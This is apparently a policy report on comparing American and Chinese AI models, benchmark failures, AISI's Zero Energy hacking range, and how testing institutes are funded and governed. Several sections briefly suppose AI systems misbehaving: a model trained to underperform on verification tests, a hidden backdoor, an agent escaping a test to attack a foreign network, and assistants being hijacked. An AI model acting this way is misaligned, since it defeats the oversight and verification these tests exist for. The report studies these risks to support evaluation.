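A model's overall lag is useful for judging the competition between countries, but a government preparing for attacks needs to know the lag in hacking ability. CAISI calculated the two separately for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to GPT-5.2's, released six months earlier, while its hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, released four months earlier. That four-month lag in hacking is at the low end of the four to seven months reported in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A government that planned around CAISI's eight-month estimate for V4 would have expected a model like GLM-5.2 to arrive later than it did.

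A lag based on average scores can also miss the first time a model completes a whole attack. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports on a Chinese model that Moonshot AI released in July. Kimi K3's overall hacking score is very uncertain because it rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 did significantly worse on that benchmark than the leading American models. The best of those gained full control of the target in about 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

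Kimi K3 attempted "The Last Ones", the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. That success came about three months after the British institute reported the first by any model. Moonshot planned to release the weights for public download within days.

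## Why estimates of the gap between countries disagree

CAISI's figure of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is one of several estimates from 2026 that seem to contradict one another. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published an estimate of four months. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap at 2.7 percent, according to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a later estimate, from October, of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Chinese model that Z.ai released in August.

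Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear what each estimate compares.

| Source | Gap | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, on nine tests in five fields |
| CAISI, July 2026 | 6 months | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | The best Chinese models with the best American ones |
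| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones, from any country |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models with closed models, on hacking only |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on hacking only |
| Stanford, reported by Caixin Global, April 2026 | 2.7% | Scores of the top American and Chinese models |

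Epoch's four-month estimate measures the gap between open and closed models, which is easy to mistake for a gap between countries because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But gpt-oss is American and open, while Alibaba keeps the weights of its larger Qwen 4 model private, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear, but Chinese models would be no closer to American ones.

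### Different tests of the same model

Several testers measured the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2, so the choice of model can't explain why their results differ. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis and found that GLM-5.2 matched an American model released 3.4 months earlier. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking.

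UK AISI got two different estimates of the gap even when it tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. The institute gives the range less weight because it has few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

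A developer's own choice of tests can make the gap almost disappear. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, it published results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. But it was far behind the leading models in the joint British and American test of hacking. Both results can be accurate, but a government can learn much about cyberattacks only from the second.

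Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public benchmarks. Epoch's index relies on public benchmarks, so its four-month estimate may be too low.

### Different rules for catching up

Even when the tests are the same, the lag depends on what counts as having caught up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from resampled data. Epoch counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the world's best model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

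This is a lenient rule. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The same data can also give a lag of about seven months, because the average gap in score was 8 points and a separate Epoch AI analysis finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

A government deciding when hospitals need better defences might prefer the lenient rule, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. But it would be misleading to present a four-month gap as proof that Chinese developers have nearly caught up.

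Estimates also depend on when the gap is measured, because a country's lag is usually shortest when it releases a new model and then grows until the next release. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. Suppose a country releases a model every six months, each four months behind at release, while the leading country improves steadily. The lag grows from four months to ten before the next release, so it averages seven months, but a tester who measures only new releases will report four.

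### Points and months

Stanford's 2.7 percent is a difference in score, which can be small even when the time lag is long. In this invented example, the test has a maximum score of 100, and Country B reaches each score nine months after Country A.

| Month | Country A | Country B | Gap in points | Country B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 85 | 40 | 45 | 9 months |
| 12 | 91 | 60 | 31 | 9 months |
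| 18 | 96 | 85 | 11 | 9 months |
| 24 | 98 | 94 | 4 | 9 months |

B is still as far behind A in time as it was before, but the gap between their scores shrinks because A has fewer and fewer questions left to get right. A newspaper that followed only the scores would wrongly report that B had almost caught up.

A percentage gap is even less meaningful on a scale like CAISI's, which has no natural zero. V4's score of 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1260, but it would be only 4 percent below if CAISI had added 10,000 points to every score.

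Reports that don't explain the scale can therefore give very different impressions of the gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3 percent, the lowest on record. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model scored 47, which is 28 percent lower. Newer American models explain part of that gap. But Artificial Analysis had also recently changed its method, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the benchmarks it added, so comparing the two percentages can't show how much the gap grew in seven weeks.

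### Release dates and hidden models

Estimates of the lag generally use release dates, because developers rarely publish the date when they finished training. For example, an American developer might finish a model in January, spend four months on safety tests and a government review, and release it in May. A Chinese developer might then finish an equally good model in June and publish the weights the same day. The lag would be one month by release date and five months by training date. Governments that delay their own companies' releases therefore shorten the measured lag, even if developers abroad make no progress.

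Release dates are the right measure for a government worried about criminals, who can't use a model until they have access to it, but a poor one for judging a rival state, because its intelligence service might use a model before its release.

Epoch notes that leading American companies sometimes withhold their most capable models from the public for safety or commercial reasons, which makes the American lead look smaller than it is. A Chinese developer could do the same, and an American tester who only downloads published weights would not be able to tell.

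Measuring the current lag is also different from predicting how long it will take to catch up. A four-month lag means that American models passed the current Chinese level four months ago. Defenders want to know when Chinese models will pass the current American level, which could take more or less than four months. UK AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

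### Whether CAISI's interest in the result explains the gap

CAISI has a duty to promote American interests, which could bias its results. One way to check is to compare its figures with those of testers who have no such duty.

The estimates are fairly close. CAISI and UK AISI both put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on hacking tasks, although the British range gave a longer lag. CAISI's overall estimates of six and eight months fall on either side of Epoch's seven-month average for the two countries. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months for V4. If bias affected CAISI's measurements, it probably added a few months at most.

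This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the testers are not fully independent. UK AISI runs joint evaluations with CAISI and relies on American companies for access to their models. Repeat tests by a Chinese institute would be a more convincing check, though that institute would have its own stake in the results.

It is also unclear whether American interests would push estimates of China's lag up or down. A commerce secretary who wants to celebrate American leadership benefits from a long estimate, while people who want stricter controls can benefit from a short one. The Center for a New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026) puts the lag at three to twelve months but stresses how fast China is catching up. The Chinese site Huxiu published a translation, whose introduction says the report uses security threats to lobby the American government to suppress China.

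Political interest may affect which models CAISI examines and how ministers describe the results more than it affects the scores. CAISI could reduce that risk by promising to assess every Chinese model above a published level, whatever the result. *Red Lines* similarly proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major release. That deadline is too short. CAISI and UK AISI took a week to publish on Kimi K3, and their overall hacking score still rested on one benchmark. CAISI took three weeks for GLM-5.2.

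### What the best model leaves out

A country's AI capability also depends on factors that tests of its best model don't measure: how many copies of a model it can run, how many organisations can build one, and how widely its people use such models.

The number of copies of a model a country can run depends on its computing power. Based on figures in Tom's Hardware, it would take about 25 of Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the peak speed of one Nvidia Rubin R200 at running models, or about five if memory speed is the limit. Two countries with equally good models could therefore differ greatly in how many hacking agents or research assistants they can run at once. A commentator quoted by NDTV expects competitive advantage to depend as much on computing and deployment as on model performance.

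A country with several strong developers is also less vulnerable to one company's failure. CAISI reported in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. Caixin's digest of the Stanford report lists 50 notable models for the United States and 30 for China, and $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States. China led in publications, with 41 percent of the top papers. These figures are useful background, but they measure activity and money rather than what anyone can do with the results.

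Wide use can matter more than a few months' lead, because a slightly weaker model is more useful to a factory that can't afford a better one. *Red Lines* says that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on some platforms, and that they are entering manufacturing, energy and car making.

Low prices help attackers too. UK AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its cyber ranges costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts only help if V4 has some chance of success, and it did worse on "The Last Ones" than Sonnet 4.5, an American model released seven months earlier.

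A lag also doesn't show whether a model is already dangerous. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Closed models had reached GLM-5.3's general level of hacking ability half a year earlier, but that lag doesn't protect people whose browsers are out of date.

Tests can't show how a developer achieved a score either. On 8 September, three American agencies accused Chinese developers of large-scale *distillation*, training a model on another model's outputs. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on it. If the accusation is right, part of China's progress depends on access to American models, and the lag could grow if American companies block that access.

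### What governments use the comparisons for

Supporters and opponents of export controls on chips both cite the lag between American and Chinese models. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened the rules on renting advanced chips in Asia to Chinese companies, and that Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. The article forecasts that the lag may grow to nine months. The length of the lag can't prove whether the controls work, because American companies also improved their models and made distillation harder during the same period, and because even a short lag might have been shorter without the controls. Comparing Chinese companies that lost rented chips with those that didn't would give better evidence, although there are few companies to compare.

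Procurement bans, such as the one in the CHINA FIREWALL bill, need different evidence. An agency choosing an email assistant should care more about whether strangers can hijack it than whether it is six months behind. Chinese models differ widely in how well they resist hijacking. DeepSeek's models did badly in CAISI's 2025 tests, while none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. A ban based on nationality would treat them alike. Its supporters can reasonably reply that a hidden backdoor might not show up in any test, and that an agency shouldn't depend on a supplier that a rival government can pressure. Neither concern depends on the size of the capability gap.

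Estimates of the gap also affect bargaining. A government that believes it is far ahead may see little reason to accept limits on its own developers. If it believes its lead is small, mutual limits become more attractive, but cheating becomes more dangerous because a rival four months behind could erase the lead with one secret project. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times that the gap is "narrow and fragile".

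### Talks and verified agreements

In September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel is a sensible start because the two sides can use it without agreeing on who is ahead or opening their laboratories. If an AI agent escapes from a test and attacks a foreign network, a prompt explanation could stop the other government from treating the attack as deliberate.

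An agreement to limit what models can do would be much harder to check. Suppose both countries promised not to build a model that could take over a company network without human help. Each could hand over its best declared model for testing, but no benchmark can show that a government doesn't have a better one. The developer might also have trained the declared model to do badly on the test. And a realistic test might require each side to reveal attack methods that its intelligence agencies want to keep secret.

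Proposals for verified agreements, such as those in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's report, therefore rely more on monitoring chips and data centres, which are harder to hide than a model. Inspectors can count chips before a model exists and without seeing a company's code, while a benchmark can only detect a dangerous ability after someone has built it.

Counting chips also has problems. Chinese companies have rented computing power in other Asian countries, so an inspector who counted only the chips inside China would have missed some of what they used. Chips from different makers vary so much in speed that a limit on their number would be meaningless without a rate for converting between them, and each country would argue for the rate that favoured it. The countries would also have to keep lowering the limit as training methods improved.

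An agreement would probably need both chip monitoring and model testing. Chip monitoring could reveal that a country had carried out a large training run it hadn't declared, and tests of the resulting model could show whether it exceeded the agreed limit. Inspectors would need access to the chips and the model, and neither government currently gives the other anything close to that.

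## Replacing tests that models have outgrown

An agreement to limit what AI models can do would have to define the limit with a test, and tests become too easy as models improve. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that models were outgrowing the hacking benchmarks just before a US deadline of 1 August for new testing standards. A government that keeps its threshold on a test that has become too easy may flag every new model, however much the models differ.

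### Three ways a benchmark fails

The most familiar failure is *saturation*, when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. Strong and weaker models then get nearly the same score, as they did on CAISI's three mathematics tests. A set of tests can also saturate only in part. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 short hacking exercises at least once, which leaves little room to measure further progress. On the same company's FrontierCyber test, which uses real software and hardware, the model didn't solve any challenges in the hardest tier.

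Contamination is harder to see because the score looks like real ability. The best sign is a drop in score when the tester switches to fresh tasks of the same difficulty. Another sign is that the model uses details of the official solution that weren't in the task.

A *faulty item* is a task with a wrong answer key, unclear instructions or a grader that rejects correct work. Testers should suspect one when strong models keep failing a task that weaker models pass, or when experts who read the failed answers judge them correct. Most faults are there from the start, but they distort results more as models improve because they account for a larger share of the failures. Suppose 80 of 500 tasks are faulty and no honest answer to them can pass. A model that solves half of the sound tasks fails 290 tasks, and the faults cause 28 percent of those failures. A model that solves 95 percent of the sound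 tasks fails 101, and the faults cause 79 percent of them.

### Two benchmarks that failed

SWE-bench Verified, a public test in which models repair real software, had flaws of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them had test cases that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

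The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked problems that were likely to be faulty. The audit found about 82 faulty problems among the 138 it covered, which is 16 percent of the full set of 500. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, a model could legitimately score at most about 84 percent. A model that scored higher might have memorized the original fixes.

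In May, three months after the audit, CAISI still gave SWE-bench Verified a tenth of the weight in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on it and the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 percent. One would expect such a narrow spread from a test with a ceiling in the mid-80s, and it probably made the models look closer in ability than they were.

Models outgrew FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, much faster than its difficulty suggested. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

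The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch found errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in Tier 4. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 percent would have meant that the best model solved about 9 percent of the sound ones, still far below 97.6 percent.

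### Zero Energy

When Claude Mythos Preview finished the hacking range "The Last Ones" in April 2026, the UK's AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon no longer distinguish between the most capable models. It then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it reported that two OpenAI models had already solved the hardest, a simulated company network called Zero Energy.

AISI's Zero Energy cyber range was a serious attempt to create a test that models had not already outgrown. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company's corporate, management and research systems sit in three separate Windows environments,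 with encrypted or signed internal traffic, security software on each machine, and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The model starts with a connection to the network but no login. To succeed, it must recover the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a route that the designers had planted. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model has to find a weakness the designers didn't know about. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review found no complete route to the goal.

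| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while its median run took about 15 hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Some headlines said the model had needed only five hours, but the median is a better guide to what it usually needs. An attacker who can run many copies at once may care more about the fastest run.

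The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. It had repeatedly raised its forecasts of hacking ability during the year, but models still improved faster than it forecast, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

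Contamination is an unlikely explanation, because the range was new and private and the models had no internet access. AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it hadn't seen in earlier ranges.

But a mistake in the configuration of Zero Energy's router let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside. This made the test easier, unlike the fault in SWE-bench Verified, which made that test harder. The result therefore can't show whether either Astra model could have broken in from outside. The mistake doesn't explain why both Astra models succeeded where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, unless only they could exploit it.

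AISI's other caveats limit how far the result applies to real companies. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team watched the network, so the test didn't measure whether a model could avoid detection. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for stored credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, as saying that the results aren't proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today".

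Some of the test's limits may instead cause it to understate what models can do. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a human helper could have improved it. Haigh notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies by themselves.

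### How hard a new test has to be

A test takes time to build, and models improve in the meantime. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models can handle, measured by how long it takes a human expert, doubles every 4.7 months. During a five-month build, that length therefore grows by a factor of

$$2^{5/4.7} \approx 2.1$$

A range that is just hard enough for the best model when design begins will be less than half as hard as it should be when it opens. It must be harder still if it is to remain useful after that. If the range takes *b* months to build and must stay useful for *u* months, and the length of the tasks that models can handle doubles every *t* months, its hardest tasks should be about 2^((b + u)/t) times as long as those the best models can handle when design begins.

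The table gives that multiple for a five-month build. The columns use three estimates based on AISI's tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By April 2026, British ministers had put the doubling time for hacking at about four months in a letter, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*.

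| Useful life after opening | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 2.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.6 times | 5.1 times | 6.7 times |
| 12 months | 4.4 times | 12 times | 19 times |
| 24 months | 12 times | 72 times | 152 times |

A designer who relied on the December estimate and wanted a test to last a year would have made its tasks about four times too short if the ministers' estimate was right. Designing a test to last two years is hardly practical at the faster rates. If models could handle one-hour tasks at the start, the designer would need tasks that take an expert 72 to 152 hours, and would have to pay experts to check that those tasks could be solved.

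Even these multiples are probably too low for cyber ranges. AISI's estimate comes from its short tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually complete the ones that take an expert 16 minutes. "The Last Ones" takes a human about 75 times as long. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, they would have needed about 29 months to get from 16-minute tasks to this range. Claude Mythos Preview finished it about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, although only in some attempts and with a token limit 40 times as high. AISI has since found that raising the limit on computing changes how fast frontier models seem to improve, as well as how capable a given model seems.

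Designers also can't easily judge what models will find hard. Irregular sorted its FrontierCyber challenges by difficulty, yet GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the "hard" ones and 30 percent of the "medium" ones. This difference may be due to chance, but a sensible institute would try new tasks on several existing models before trusting its own difficulty labels.

Models are less likely to outgrow a range with adjustable difficulty. If every model takes over the network, the testers can add a security team, install the missing updates or move the starting point outside the network. That may take weeks, while building a new range takes months. AISI plans similar changes for the next version of Zero Energy, with stronger isolation between parts of the network and separate tests that start inside and outside it.

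### Changing the tasks without losing the scale

If an old model scored 90 percent on the old test and a new model scores 40 percent on a harder one, those scores don't show how much better the new model is. The usual solution is to keep some old tasks as *anchor items*. An institute with 100 tasks might keep 30, replace the other 70, and run both old and new models on the updated test. It would then refit the statistical model, such as the item response theory model behind CAISI's scale, to all the results. The overlap shows how difficult the new tasks are compared with the old ones.

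The example below uses invented numbers. The institute has fitted the new test separately from the old one, so the new scale's zero point is arbitrary. The anchors show how far to shift the new scale to match the old one.

| Anchor | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 180 | 520 |
| B | 850 | 340 | 510 |
| C | 1000 | 470 | 530 |
| D | 1150 | 430 | 720 |

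Anchors A, B and C suggest adding 520 points to new scores, so a model that scores 780 on the new scale would have scored 1300 on the old one. Anchor D is much easier for the new models than its old difficulty predicts, perhaps because it leaked into their training data. If the institute averaged the differences for all four anchors, it would add 570 points and put the model at 1350. CAISI's scores imply that the best American models gained about 55 points a month, so the extra 50 points would look like nearly a month of progress that never happened. The institute should look for anchors like D and drop them before it sets the scale.

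Old models have to remain available too. If a company withdraws a closed model, nobody can run it on the new tasks. Open-weight models make better long-term references because an institute can keep its own copy.

An anchor is most informative if the old and the new model each solve it some of the time. GPT-5.5 scored about 460 points above GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. On a task halfway between them in difficulty, the older model should succeed about 21 percent of the time and the newer one 79 percent. If the institute waits until the gap is twice as large, those success rates become about 7 and 93 percent, and it needs many more runs to get the same information. It can fill the gap with models released in between, if it tested them.

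Zero Energy would be a poor anchor by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and the Astra models always did, so its difficulty lies between their abilities, but the results can't show how far apart the models are. Once AISI corrects the router and changes the starting points, Zero Energy will be a different test, so AISI should run all three models on the new version before comparing them with later ones.

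### When to start the next test

An institute could replace its tests on a fixed schedule or when a model reaches a warning score. If models improve by 55 points a month, the best model will go from solving 65 percent of a set of equally difficult tasks to solving about 90 percent in five months. So an institute that needs five months to build a replacement should start by the time the best model reaches 65 percent. If the tasks vary widely in difficulty, scores rise more slowly and the institute has more time.

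Zero Energy would never have given such a warning, because GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, always failed and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, always succeeded. AISI first used the range in November, so the best available model had probably outgrown it before it was finished. It is safer to start building the next cyber range before the current one opens. If each takes five months and the institute wants a new one every two months, it needs two or three teams working in parallel.

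Replacing all the tasks frequently makes scores harder to compare over time, because each link between an old and a new scale adds some error. If each link is uncertain by 20 points and the errors are independent, four links in a row are uncertain by about 40 points. A good compromise is to replace some of the tasks several times a year and keep the anchors longer.

A test can still be useful after the leading models all score equally well on it. Both Astra models had perfect records on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long and cost 2.6 times as much, so they could still be ranked by time and cost. The range can also show when weaker models catch up. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and AISI can check his forecast by running each major open-weight release on Zero Energy.

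### Whether to publish retired tasks

Publishing old tasks lets outsiders find mistakes and check past claims, which matters most for influential private tests such as CAISI's PortBench. Test writers would also have a reason to be careful if they knew their tasks would eventually become public.

The main objection to publishing retired tasks is that developers may train on them, which could raise their models' scores on similar tasks still in use. Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. A correct answer to a question about nerve agents is still dangerous after testers retire the question, and the records of how the Astra models broke into Zero Energy may contain techniques that work on real networks.

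An institute could publish half of each harmless batch, chosen at random, and keep the other half private. If later models do much better on the published half, the difference directly measures contamination. The institute should keep the anchors secret for as long as it uses them. It could share dangerous tasks only with a partner institute.

### Who supplies new tasks

AISI first adapted public hacking exercises, then began building its own ranges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the public exercises were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented defenders who monitor a network. A testing institute may not have enough specialists to build such tests alone, so AISI worked with SpecterOps on Zero Energy, and CAISI hired Signature Science for questions about chemical and biological weapons. In November 2024, AISI also sought ideas more widely by offering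 a bounty for new tests.

Outside suppliers of tests have conflicts of interest. A developer that writes a test knows what is in it, and a company that sells tests has little reason to disclose their faults. The institute should therefore have people who didn't write the tasks try to solve a sample of them. On Zero Energy, even a review by the country's cybersecurity agency didn't prevent the router mistake. A human team told to break in and report every unintended shortcut might have caught it.

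Real events can supply tasks as well. Software makers fix new security flaws every week, and a model can't have trained on a flaw that nobody had found when its training ended. But the difficulty of these tasks varies from month to month, so testers still need anchors to compare results.

NIST's evaluation programme, launched in July 2026, already keeps its test data private, and the same arrangement would suit tests for dangerous capabilities. But keeping data private protects only against contamination. Zero Energy was private, yet models saturated it on its first day, and its builders missed a fault in it.

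Guidance on evaluation could also cover retiring tests, so that each institute doesn't have to invent its own rules. In August 2026, NIST released draft guidance called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation). Such guidance would help most if it asked testers to publish, with every benchmark, the score at which they will replace it, the share of tasks that independent experts have checked, and the date of the last check. A minister who reads that a model scored 81 percent could then see whether the test was still useful.

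## The institute that runs the tests: mandate, money and independence

A testing institute has to test new models, replace old tests, advise officials and publish what it safely can. It needs specialists, computing power, access to unreleased models and staff with security clearances. It also needs enough legal protection that a minister can't close it over an unwelcome result.

### What the work costs

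In May 2026 IFP, an American think tank, estimated what the US centre, then called CAISI, would need to do everything the Trump administration had asked of it. IFP consulted organisations that test models and compared its figures with staffing at similar bodies, including UK AISI.

| Task | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Build tests and standards | $24.6 million |
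| Monitor AI progress and run tests | $13.7 million |
| Share findings, work with industry and shape international standards | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff, computing, contractors and overheads | About $32 million |
| Total | $84 million |

IFP also priced a smaller centre at $26 million. That centre could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but would have to drop many of its secondary tasks.

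Most of the money would go to staff. IFP budgets about $350,000 per employee, adds 10 percent for other overheads, and then adds 18 percent of that total for contractors and computing. That comes to about $454,000 per employee, so $84 million would support about 185 people, $26 million about 57, and $10 million only 22. Those 22 would have to cover hacking, biology, chemistry, foreign models and standards, and keeping cyber ranges up to date could alone take two or three teams.

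Computing is a small part of the estimate because running a test is fairly cheap. At the prices UK AISI gave, a hundred full-length attempts at one of its ranges with Opus 4.6 would cost about $8,500, roughly what IFP allows for nine days of one employee's time. Secure computing costs far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with its own high-security facilities, which would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. An institute would need similar facilities for developers to trust it with the weights of unreleased models.

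IFP's estimate for building tests is probably too low. It assumes that most tests can run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move to other work. Hacking tests are unlikely to last that long, since models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. An institute will therefore have to keep paying the people who build hacking tests.

### Why there are two figures for the American budget

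The US centre receives $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (November 2026). But *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, August 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, put its budget at $15 million.

Sexton took the higher figure, $15 million, from IFP, which adds half of a loan to the centre's regular funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The centre also had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects. The 2026 fiscal year ended on 30 September, so by November the lower figure was the better guide to what the centre could count on.

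The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for the centre, close to IFP's cost estimate for the smaller version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The British and American institutes compared

The Associated Press reports that the American centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. That is about as much as IFP thinks the United States needs to spend. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the government's budget. That comparison isn't very useful, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

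| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Legal basis | No law of its own; the government announced plans for one by November 2024 | No law of its own; a House committee approved a bill in June 2026 |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power to block a release | None | None |
| Results published since July 2026 | Tests of American and Chinese models, including Zero Energy in December | Assessments of two Chinese models in July, one of them joint with UK AISI |

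The institutes differ most in money and publication, since neither can force a developer to do anything. Ilott and Leung expected a law to give the British institute more power and independence, and to show developers how to work with it. Two years later, the institute still relied on voluntary agreements. A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it couldn't stop a foreign developer from launching elsewhere first or the US government from asking American companies to withhold their models.

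The American centre would gain more from a law of its own, because since 2025 the administration has changed the centre's name twice and its priorities at least once without asking Congress.

### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became the centre's director in April and lasted four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising where he used to work. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

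The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a struggle between the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and allies of the industry over who should control AI testing. It reports that announcements about the centre's testing disappeared from NIST's website during the struggle.

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the pause would last while the government implemented Executive Order 14409.

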